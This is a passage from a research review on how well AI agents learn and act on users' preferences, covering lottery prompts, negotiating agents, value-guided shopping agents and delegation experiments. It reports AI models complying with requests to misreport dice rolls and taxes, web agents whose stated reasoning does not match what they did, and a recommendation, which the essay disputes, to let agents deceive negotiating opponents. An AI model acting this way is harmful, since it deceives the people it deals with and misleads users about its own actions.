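Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly, and Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. Relying on past behaviour instead of survey answers can therefore also mislead an agent. If the traveller gave her husband the aisle seat on the way out, an agent that copied her last choice would give it to him again on the way home, when she may think it is her turn.

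### Saying no to AI and then using it

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a gap between whether people say they would use AI for a task and whether they do. They wrote 24 short tasks, half of them very easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming another word for "enjoy". One sample of Americans read the tasks and chose whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with an AI model's help. A separate sample of 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot available below the answer box.

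| Tasks | Preferred to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who had to find one used AI.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But they compared groups, so they can't show that any individual was wrong about her own use. Their question also asked what people would prefer, and someone may prefer to do a task herself and still expect to use AI. Finally, they counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as having used AI, including people who were only curious or wanted to check an answer they already had.

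Although the two samples differed, the gap runs in a familiar direction. People say they would pay more for worthy things than they do, Swiss respondents accepted more immigrants than voters had, and here people claimed more independence than others showed. Each time, the imagined answer is the more flattering one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* suggests the same explanation for its own gap, since refusing to harm anyone may look better than harming one person to save five. An earlier experiment, *What we say and what we do*, also found people more willing to hurt others for money when the money and the harm were real.

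If survey answers about AI agents are biased in the same direction, they may understate how much people will hand over to an agent that is one click away. But people's decisions to use an agent aren't necessarily a better guide to what they want than their answers are. The people who used the chatbot finished no faster on average than those who didn't, and they reported slightly more mental effort. Someone who said she would rather add 27 and 56 herself may have been right about her interests, even if she then asked the chatbot.

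General attitudes were a better predictor in this study than in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. Participants rated four statements, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", on a ten-point scale. For each extra point in their average score, their odds of using AI on a task were about 30% higher, enough to move a 47% chance to about 53%. The study measured actual use of a chatbot rather than another survey answer. Unlike Wheeler and colleagues, Yu and colleagues did not hold trust in the AI constant, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Participants also rated the statements after finishing the tasks, so relying on the chatbot may have made them feel more positive about AI, or want to sound more positive.

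### The privacy paradox

The best-known gap between what people say and what they do concerns personal data. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied MIT undergraduates who were each offered $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and promised some students a pizza in return. Those promised pizza were much more likely to hand over the addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. Small obstacles also affected which digital wallet students chose for the bitcoin. They tended to take one near the top of the list, even if another suited their stated preferences better.

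The legal scholar Daniel Solove, in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), and Colnago and colleagues question whether studies of the paradox show that people don't mean what they say about privacy. They argue that many of these studies compare a general concern with a particular disclosure, which violates the compatibility principle. The pizza experiment is also unusual because the students got the pizza while their friends lost privacy.

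If Solove is right, the gap should shrink when the survey describes the disclosure itself. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) tested this in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*. In 2022 they asked Hungarian internet users how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, to give researchers their social media data in various imagined studies. The vignettes specified the platforms, the data, the time required and the payment. Nine months later they invited the same people to take part in a real study much like the ones described.

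Of the 769 eligible people, 62% accepted the consent form and 21% donated their data. Those who had given higher answers tended to get further, but the relationship was only moderate, at 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that predicted nobody would donate would be right 79% of the time. The vignettes were also less successful than the Swiss ones at showing what mattered. People's answers were more closely related to their attitudes, and their donations to demographic characteristics.

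So asking a specific question is not enough to close the gap between answers and actions, although much of the gap here may have little to do with privacy. About two-thirds of those who consented never finished the process, which required them to request their files from Google and Facebook, download them, upload them to another site and complete a 30-minute questionnaire. Voting on a citizenship application takes hardly more effort than answering a survey about one, which may be why the Swiss answers matched behavior better.

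Effort could also explain why the two privacy studies had opposite results. The MIT students shared more than their stated concern for privacy would suggest, but they only had to type a few addresses. The Hungarians, who had to spend an afternoon downloading files, shared less than they had agreed to. An agent with access to someone's accounts could send the same files in seconds. With such an agent, many of the people who consented and then gave up would have donated everything, without the chance to change their minds along the way.

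## Can people tell an agent what they want?

People who write instructions for an agent know that it will act on them, and they can write as much as they like. If they can describe what they want accurately, the agent has little need for their survey answers or past choices. To test how accurately people can do this, Ellis and Huang compared participants' instructions with their choices between lotteries.

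### Thirteen choices and a prompt

The 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the prompt and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they each made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang compared with the predictions of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. For each subject, one copy received only the earlier choices and the other received only the prompt.

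Subjects had good reason to write a useful prompt, because Ellis and Huang paid each of them for one lottery, which could come from the subject's own later choices or from an agent's. Ellis and Huang didn't tell subjects that these later choices would be used to score the agents, because subjects might then have chosen whatever they had told the agent to choose.

| What the agent knew about the subject | Later choices predicted |
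|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written prompt | 71% |
| An AI-written description based on her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Using choices instead of prompts gives one more correct prediction in about 30, a difference that is statistically clear but that a user would hardly notice. Still, compared with knowing nothing about the user, choices improved accuracy 1.5 times as much as prompts did.

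Even on the easiest problems, where one lottery was much better, the agent with the choices matched subjects 99% of the time and the agent with the prompt 95%. The agent with the prompt may have taken some prompts too literally. Someone who asks for the highest chance of winning probably wouldn't give up a much larger prize to raise that chance by one percentage point.

The test favoured choices over prompts in one respect. Seven of the 13 later problems were earlier ones with slightly different numbers or with prizes ten times as large. An agent that had seen the subject's earlier choices could do well on these by repeating them, whereas a subject writing a prompt had to describe a general rule.

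In another respect it favoured prompts. Ellis and Huang left out six people whose prompts said nothing useful, such as one who wrote "select A", and real users will sometimes write prompts like that. (They also left out 23 who had pasted in text, since an AI might have written it.)

The result is even weaker evidence about survey answers. The prompts averaged 239 characters, enough for a few sentences about which risks to take and when. A rating of willingness to take risks is a single number, even if the person would give a similar one next year. Ellis and Huang note that earlier studies comparing stated and revealed preferences with AI used rating scales of this kind and didn't reward accuracy. An agent given only such a rating would probably have scored below 71%, but they didn't test one.

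### How much one choice reveals

Two of the 13 choices were enough, on average, for an agent to do as well as the prompt, provided they came from the harder problems. Two choices from the easiest problems raised the match rate only from 65% to 68%.

A little algebra shows why the problem matters so much. Economists often assume that the utility of winning *x* dollars is

U(*x*) = *x*<sup>1−*r*</sup> / (1 − *r*),

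where *r* measures risk aversion. At *r* = 0, every extra dollar is worth the same to a person, and she cares only about the average payment. As *r* rises, each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, so she will give up more to avoid a gamble.

Suppose the traveller takes a sure $10 over a 60% chance of $20. The gamble pays $12 on average, so she has given up $2 for certainty. If *r* is below 1, her choice implies that

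10<sup>1−*r*</sup> > 0.6 × 20<sup>1−*r*</sup>.

Dividing both sides by 20<sup>1−*r*</sup> leaves 0.5<sup>1−*r*</sup> > 0.6. Taking logarithms gives 1 − *r* < ln 0.6 / ln 0.5, or about 0.74, so *r* is above about 0.26.

If she also chooses an 80% chance of $20 over the sure $10, the same calculation puts *r* below about 0.68. From those two answers, an agent can predict her choices when the prizes are quite different. For example, she should prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but prefer that gamble to a sure $10.

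An easier question would have been much less informative. If she takes $10 over a 30% chance of $20, the agent can rule out only values of *r* below about −0.74, which belong to people who love gambling. Nearly everyone would make that choice, so an agent could have guessed it.

An instruction such as "don't take big risks" is hard to turn into a number. It is consistent with both an *r* of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.6, so an agent would have to guess which one the person meant.

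The algebra assumes that people never contradict themselves. If the traveller takes the sure $10 today and the 60% gamble tomorrow, no value of *r* makes her strictly prefer both. Ellis and Huang therefore compared Claude with an economic model that includes *logit* errors. These errors follow the formula AI researchers use to learn from people's choices, where β measures how reliably the traveller picks the better option.

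Suppose β is 1. If *r* is 0.5, the sure $10 has a utility of 6.32 and the gamble an expected utility of 5.37, so she takes the $10 about 72% of the time. If *r* is 0, she takes it about 12% of the time. Now suppose she faces the choice three times and takes the $10 twice, then the gamble. That sequence has a probability of about 0.145 if *r* is 0.5 (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.28) and 0.013 if *r* is 0 (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88). Her choices are more than ten times as likely if *r* is 0.5, so they are evidence for 0.5 over 0 even though she contradicted herself.

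Ellis and Huang used a computer to find the value of *r* that made each subject's first 13 choices most probable. The fitted model predicted 75% of the later choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%, so Claude seems to have learned about as much from the choices as a standard economic model could. But the economic model can only be used when every prize and its probability have been specified, while Claude can also read a description of two flights for which nobody has worked out those numbers.

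### What people left out of their prompts

The prompts did worse even though a taste for risk can be described in words. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description of each subject's preferences from her 13 choices, following the instructions that she had received. An agent given these descriptions scored 73%, nearly as much as one given the choices themselves, which suggests that people mostly left out information that can be put into words.

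Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the subjects' prompts. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as the subjects did, while the subjects used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude. Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it difficult to articulate their preferences. Impatience may be part of the explanation. Few people would write 1,500 characters about lotteries for a small bonus, and the gap between prompts and choices was smaller for subjects who described themselves as more patient.

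Writing more like Claude didn't reliably help either. The gap tended to shrink as a subject's prompt became more similar to Claude's description, but similarity explained only about 1% of the variation. GPT-5.4 scored 71% when it predicted from descriptions it had written itself, no better than with the subjects' own prompts, and 74% with Claude's descriptions. So an AI summary of someone's choices can lose information too, depending on which model writes it.

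Prompts did worst for people whose choices violated the usual theory of rational choice. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so under the theory their preference should stay the same.

Six of the 13 problems tested for reversals like this, and a subject could show up to four. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Among people who showed none, the agents' match rates did not differ significantly. Someone who accepts less in exchange for certainty but takes long shots when nothing is certain may not know she does this, so she may be unable to tell an agent about it, though her choices can still show it.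 But if she forms her preferences as she chooses, as the research on preference reversals suggests, she may have no rule to describe.

### Knowing whether an agent has understood

Before making the later choices, subjects picked which agent would act for them in one set of problems that could determine their pay. The agent given the choices was more accurate for 46% of subjects, the agent given the prompt was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance (*p* = 0.133).

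Most subjects picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. On average, subjects who relied on their prompt wrongly believed it was a better guide than their choices. Those who relied on their choices were right on average that these were the better guide, but they greatly overestimated the advantage.

This result may understate how well people can judge their own explanations. With only 13 problems, one lucky prediction could decide which agent counted as better. Some subjects who picked the "wrong" agent may have picked the one that would have done better over a hundred problems.

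A developer could give the agent both the prompt and the user's past choices, but the model would then have to follow one or the other when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that the two led to different predictions in about a quarter of problems. In those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They think the difference reflects training, since Anthropic's methods put more emphasis on users' stated goals. A user who switched between these models could get different decisions even if her prompt and past choices stayed the same.

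### Why people say they want help

People might also give poor instructions because they misjudge their own reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that has to guess when to offer to draft an email. The researchers asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of requests and picked the request in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft a reply to.

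The requests varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. In one urgent but easy request, a director needs new percentages on a slide within an hour. In a demanding but not urgent one, the chief legal officer wants a full plan for complying with new rules by the end of next month.

Participants mostly wanted help with the demanding requests. Across the 16 requests, effort had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people preferred AI help, and urgency had a correlation of about zero. But when they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average. Lai and colleagues compared three sets of weights for predicting the picks:

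| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Picks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' picks | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

An assistant would therefore have done slightly better by ignoring what participants said was important. Lai and colleagues conclude that relying on people's stated preferences actively misleads designers, but this table is weak support for such a strong claim. The best and worst weights differ by only 27 picks out of 750. The best weights were also derived from the same picks they predicted, apparently with none held back for testing.

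Participants ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 means most important. This is at most a slight preference for urgency, and weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate it. The weights were also the same for everyone, so they can't show whether a participant who put urgency first was wrong about her own picks, which an assistant learning about her would need to know.

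The ranking question didn't quite match the picks either. It asked how important each factor was to an email being "worth drafting", without mentioning AI. A request from the director with a one-hour deadline may well be worth answering first without being worth handing to an AI, because updating the slide might take less time than checking the AI's version.

Urgency may have made participants want AI help more for some requests and less for others, so that the effects cancelled out. They seemed keener on help with urgent routine requests than with urgent unfamiliar ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. When choosing, they gave urgency as the reason for about a fifth of their picks, but two-thirds of them mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that participants mentioned urgency more in hindsight because stressful deadlines are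 easier to remember, and because wanting to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid work.

The picks were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference, one about factors and one about imagined cases. Nobody had a real email to send or a director waiting, and an imagined deadline may not create much pressure. In a real job, people might ask for more help with urgent emails, and their rankings would then be a better guide than their picks.

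One of Lai and colleagues' results agrees with Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. Participants who were comfortable with AI ranked urgency and effort about equally, while those who were uncomfortable put urgency first and effort close to last. Ellis and Huang found that prompts did worse than choices by a smaller margin among people who were comfortable with AI. Neither study shows that comfort makes people better at describing what they want, and in Lai and colleagues' data, how often participants used AI made no significant difference.

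### Skill at instructing an agent

In the lottery study, people may have written bad prompts because they didn't know what they wanted or because they couldn't say it. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) separates these two explanations by giving everyone the same goal. Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. If their agents agreed on $20,000, each side gained $2,000, and if they failed to agree, neither gained anything.

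Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus based on the average gain. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their own in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Since they all wanted the largest gain, differences in taste should not have affected the results.

The results still varied, if anything more than when people haggled directly. Part of this variation is chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But some people's agents did better than others across different opponents. According to Imas and colleagues, people's personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, even though the agents had no information about the people who instructed them. The content of the prompts explained 63%.

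Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal *machine fluency*. It differs from skill at haggling. Traits such as gender and personality predicted results both when people negotiated themselves and when agents negotiated for them, but sometimes in opposite directions. A person who haggles well at a car dealership may therefore do badly when she sends an agent.

They compare a prompt to a contract with an employee. No contract covers every situation, but an employer usually has some idea of what an employee will do in the situations it leaves out. She may not know this about an AI agent, since she can't see what it is trying to achieve beyond her instructions. For example, she might tell it to pay no more than $20,000 and not think to say whether it should turn down a deal at $20,050.

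This problem differs from the one in the lottery study, because a user who understands her own preferences perfectly could still fail to get an agent to follow them. Two users with identical preferences, who might give identical survey answers, could get very different deals because one writes better prompts.

### Bargaining for coworkers' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a similar test with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded without consulting its user again. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

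Some people gave their agents firm instructions about negotiating style. One asked his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers, and another wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice. But aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what it sold for, or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and most of the $6 difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for that.

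Being aggressive probably didn't help much, since the agents weren't simply ignoring their users. One employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout. The person who asked for low opening offers presumably wanted to pay less and was guessing at how to do it. The person who wanted to seem nice cared about the manner itself, so the price alone wouldn't show whether his agent had served him well.

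With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) covered more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with prompts written by people. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock. Whether "negotiate hard" is a good instruction may therefore depend on how much the user minds losing the deal.

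The used-car experiment and Project Deal seem to disagree about how much prompts and models matter. In the used-car experiment, Imas and colleagues found that prompts mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

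Anthropic looked only at whether the instructions were aggressive, whereas Imas and colleagues compared whole prompts. Anthropic also based the agents' instructions on employees' answers to questions, not on prompts the employees wrote themselves. If Claude asked everyone about prices and style, people who would have written poor prompts may have given nearly as much useful information as the rest. That would be a good reason for agents to interview their users, but Project Deal had no comparison group of people who wrote their own prompts.

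A short interview can still miss an important fact. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarks that the agent had modelled his preferences uncannily well. Even so, he presumably had no use for a second identical snowboard.

Training the agent to repeat his past choices might not have prevented this. A record that he had bought that snowboard would be strong evidence that he liked it, so the agent might have bought another. It would need to understand that people rarely want two of the same snowboard, though they may buy the same coffee every week. The easiest way to find out whether he wanted another would have been to ask him before paying.

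Like the lottery subjects, users could not reliably tell which agent served them better, even after seeing the results. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker one in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Nearly half said they would pay for such a service, although the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents.

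### Giving an agent a value to follow

A user could tell her agent what she cares about in general, much as she would in a survey, instead of describing a task in detail. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how web agents handle such general statements. They built copies of sites such as Amazon, Google Flights and Airbnb and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a flight. In some runs, the instructions described a 30-year-old called Sarah who held a broad value, such as frugality or tradition. In others, she had a more concrete preference, such as saving money or buying vegan products. In the rest, the agents had only the task.

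Agents given a user's concrete preference tended to act on it directly, for instance by searching for discounted headphones and setting a price filter. Agents given a user's value usually first worked out what it meant in that setting. One that knew Sarah valued tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafés. Both kinds of instruction moved the agents towards suitable choices, but a value left more room for interpretation. *Universalism*, which covers concern for other people and for nature, could mean buying from a local business, choosing organic milk or picking shoes that last longer, and Sarah might care about only one of these.

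The agents could also justify almost any choice as fitting the user's value. When nothing on the page suited the value, an agent might argue that organic milk was innovative. Other agents stated a sensible plan and then did something else. One set out to find a traditional café, but filtered for places with more than four stars and took the first result. A user who read only its reasoning would think it had followed her value.

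Discount and bestseller badges made this worse. When Sarah valued frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when similar ones without a badge cost less. When given a value, GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps to finish tasks without badges and 2.6 steps with them. Only some of the tasks had badges, but the difference remained after Gebreegziabher and colleagues adjusted for task type. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and badges may affect newer models less.

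Much of a value's meaning can be lost when an agent applies it to a purchase, as happened with frugality. The instructions defined frugality as restraint in acquiring things and resourceful use of what one already has. A frugal person might keep her old headphones, or pay more for a pair she could repair. The agents were told to buy headphones, so they treated frugality as a reason to look for a bargain.

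Sarah was fictional, so nobody could check whether she would have approved of a purchase. Instead, the researchers judged whether each purchase fitted the value in the instructions, and a real person with that value might disagree with them.

Agents given no value or preference still favoured cheap and popular products. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% of the options. A thrifty user might therefore be pleased with an agent that had learned nothing about her, and think it had understood her instructions. Someone who would rather pay more for quality would need to give clearer instructions to overcome that default and get an equally good result.

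## Do people want an agent to act as they would?

An agent that could predict exactly what its user would do might still serve her badly by doing the same thing. Suppose an airline cancels her flight home and offers her a $50 voucher at the desk. She is tired and there is a queue behind her, so she takes it. If her agent were handling the claim, she might want it to hold out for $200. Or suppose the airline loses her suitcase. She would fill in the claim form honestly herself, but she might tell her agent to get as much as it can, and then not ask how it did so. In both cases an agent that copied her behaviour would get her less than she wanted, though she would probably be happier to explain her wishes in the first case.

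### What changes when an agent acts

People who delegate a decision to an agent have to make it earlier. The traveller must tell her agent what to accept before she knows what the airline will offer, so her instruction has to cover a range of offers. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) suggest that deciding in advance leads people to take a broader view, consider the other side's position and rely on norms such as fairness.

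An agent also puts distance between its user and the people her decision affects. De Melo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are less fair to those who are socially or physically remote, and that effect would lead people to give their agents selfish instructions. The user is also further from the act itself, since she can ask for the largest payment possible without writing down a false price for her suitcase.

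She may also be able to blame the agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) summarises several experiments in which people delegated to other people. In one, participants who could have decided for themselves how much money to give away tended to choose agents who would give the least. In another, people who would have been generous when choosing directly were less generous when they could delegate. But when the people affected could punish someone for an unfair result, the agents chose more fairly, and delegation did about as little harm as deciding directly.

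People might instead be stricter with an agent than with themselves, because they are answerable for what it does. If the traveller makes a tasteless joke to a hotel manager in person, she can see his reaction and apologise, but if her agent makes the joke in an email, it goes out in her name and she may not hear about it for days.

### Programming a car in advance

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested some of these ideas with imaginary self-driving cars. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes their first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played ten rounds of a game with three other people. In every round, their car came to a stop and they chose whether to run the air conditioning. Each person gained by running it, but the group did better if everyone left it off. Half decided each time the car stopped, while the other half programmed their car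 in advance. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) reports that the people who programmed their cars were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), Gratch said earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to expect the opposite, that people would become more selfish. The effect also had little to do with how selfish or selfless participants said they were. An agent therefore couldn't have predicted from a user's answer to a question about her values how much her decision would change if she made it in advance.

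*User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, by Carne, describes four more experiments, which brought the total to 1,225 participants. One supported the researchers' explanation that programming makes the immediate, selfish reward less prominent. In another, people cooperated more even though they could reprogram the car during the game, so being unable to change their minds can't fully explain the effect. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game with no cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found it among Chinese participants as well. When the cars in that study came with a default decision that participants could change, a more cooperative default led to more cooperation at the end. What people tell an agent to do may therefore depend partly on the default its developer chose.

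The 2018 experiments used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants offered more, and were more likely to reject unfair offers, when they acted through an agent than when they dealt with the other person directly. In a further experiment, participants who decided in advance which offers they would accept, without an agent, also rejected unfair offers more often. Deciding in advance therefore seems to have mattered more than acting through a machine.

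Insisting on fairness in this way can cost people money. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 leaves with nothing, and when participants bargained against an opponent who kept making unfair offers, those who used agents were less likely to reach a deal. Whether the agent served them well depends on whether they cared more about the money or about not giving in. The traveller has the same choice to make about her voucher, since what she accepts under pressure at the desk can differ from her instruction, which reflects what she thinks an airline ought to pay.

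Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of six. Each player began with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached a target of 120, everyone kept what they had left. If the group fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when participants chose one of five simple agents to play for them and seven of eight when they set an agent's rules themselves.

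With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that agents helped by holding people to their plans, since a player who feels betrayed in round four can't retaliate if her agent is already committed to a strategy. Yet most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People may prefer to decide for themselves even when they do better by delegating.

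Handing decisions to machines can also make people less considerate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) had online drivers steer small robotic cars by remote control. He found that automatic safety systems could weaken the drivers' habit of giving way to each other. A driver who leaves coordination to a safety system doesn't have to think about the other driver, whereas de Melo and colleagues' participants had to work out a rule.

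### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people behaved less honestly when they acted through machines. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest participants earned 35 cents and those who reported ten sixes earned 60.

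Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". They could choose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on, ranging from accurate to all sixes. Or they could set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

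| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing training examples | 50% |
| By setting a dial | 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the last three conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly identical.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" knows exactly what she is asking for, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and still think of herself as honest.

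The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing that position, and about the same share of participants chose it. People might also have chosen the middle because it looks reasonable. The training examples are less affected, since one of the three sets was honest and half of the participants chose it.

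Köbis and colleagues had not expected that only 75% of those who wrote rules would be honest, and neither the scoring nor deniability explains it. These participants had to state every lie, but they wrote the rule once, before the program made its reports, and didn't have to repeatedly look at a 2 and type a 6.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. Participants said about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating, although independent readers put the figure at 40%. Participants didn't ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. In a similar experiment, people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

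The human and AI agents differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Ending the user's message with a ban on misreporting reduced compliance more than any other warning.

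This can affect what an instruction means. A manager who tells an employee to get the best result he can may be counting on his conscience to rule out some methods. An agent without such scruples could follow the same instruction by lying, even if the manager never wanted it to. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as more people delegate to AI systems built to please them, and warns that the resulting distrust could keep people from using agents where they would help.

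It is hard to say what the people who turned the dial wanted. Perhaps they wanted the extra cents without having to lie themselves, in which case an agent trained on their own honest reports would have disappointed them. Or perhaps they regretted having the option at all. After trying both reporting for themselves and instructing agents, 74% of participants in both the dice and the tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

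### How both results can hold

Part of the explanation may be that delegation could hardly have made people more honest about their dice, since 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls. In the air conditioning game, many people gave in to temptation when they decided on the spot, which left room for cooperation to increase.

The two tasks also differ in what people feel at the moment they act. In the game, the temptation of an immediate reward makes them more selfish. With the dice, the discomfort of typing a 6 when the screen shows a 2 keeps them honest. People who decide in advance feel neither, so they may be kinder in the game and less honest with the dice than they would be in the moment.

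The instructions also took different forms. De Melo and colleagues' participants had to say what the car should do, which is closer to writing a rule for each number than to turning a dial. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people program their cars with a dial that runs from "protect the environment" to "maximise my comfort". If vague instructions make people selfish, much of the extra cooperation should disappear.

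People may also treat some tasks as games to win. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of trading and negotiation in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. A user might therefore tell her agent to be generous when it shares a road and ruthless when it sells her car, and both instructions would reflect what she wants.

### Letting an agent deceive

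Negotiators can be tempted to bluff about another offer or pretend to be angry. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people which tactics they would endorse, including outright lies, withholding information and using negative emotions to manipulate the other side. People were more willing to use deceptive tactics through a virtual representative, according to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020). Lucas thought inexperienced negotiators might feel uncomfortable using such tactics in person, but "they have no problem programming an agent to do that."

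Some people's past behaviour would be a poor guide to what they want an agent to do. An inexperienced negotiator may never have bluffed because she was afraid of doing it badly, while someone else may never have bluffed because she thinks it is wrong. Their records would look the same, so an agent that inferred a principle from them would be wrong about the first negotiator.

Experience also changed what people endorsed. Mell and colleagues had participants negotiate with a program that was either tough or fair, and either nice or nasty in the emotions it displayed. Those who faced a tough opponent were more willing to let their own representative deceive, even if the opponent hadn't deceived them. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' conclusion that meeting tough negotiators is enough to make people "forsake their qualms and embrace deception". Whether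 the opponent had been nice or nasty made no significant difference.

Young also reports their advice that designers should let agents become more deceptive when the other side is tough, because users may otherwise be dissatisfied. That may be a good prediction of satisfaction, but it is a weaker argument for letting an agent lie, because the person it lies to has not agreed to this. The argument also assumes that the user's view after a hard negotiation is the one that counts. She might be just as dissatisfied a week later, when she has calmed down and finds out what her agent said.

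### What an agent may say about people

Disclosures allow a more direct comparison between what people would do and what they would let an agent do. Guo and colleagues compared messages written by people and by AI agents. Each participant judged nine possible messages in each of ten situations. The messages varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. One set ranged from the vaguest message, about an unnamed friend settling into a healthier routine, to the most revealing, about "Emily" jogging in the park every morning, attending meetings at a named centre and starting therapy.

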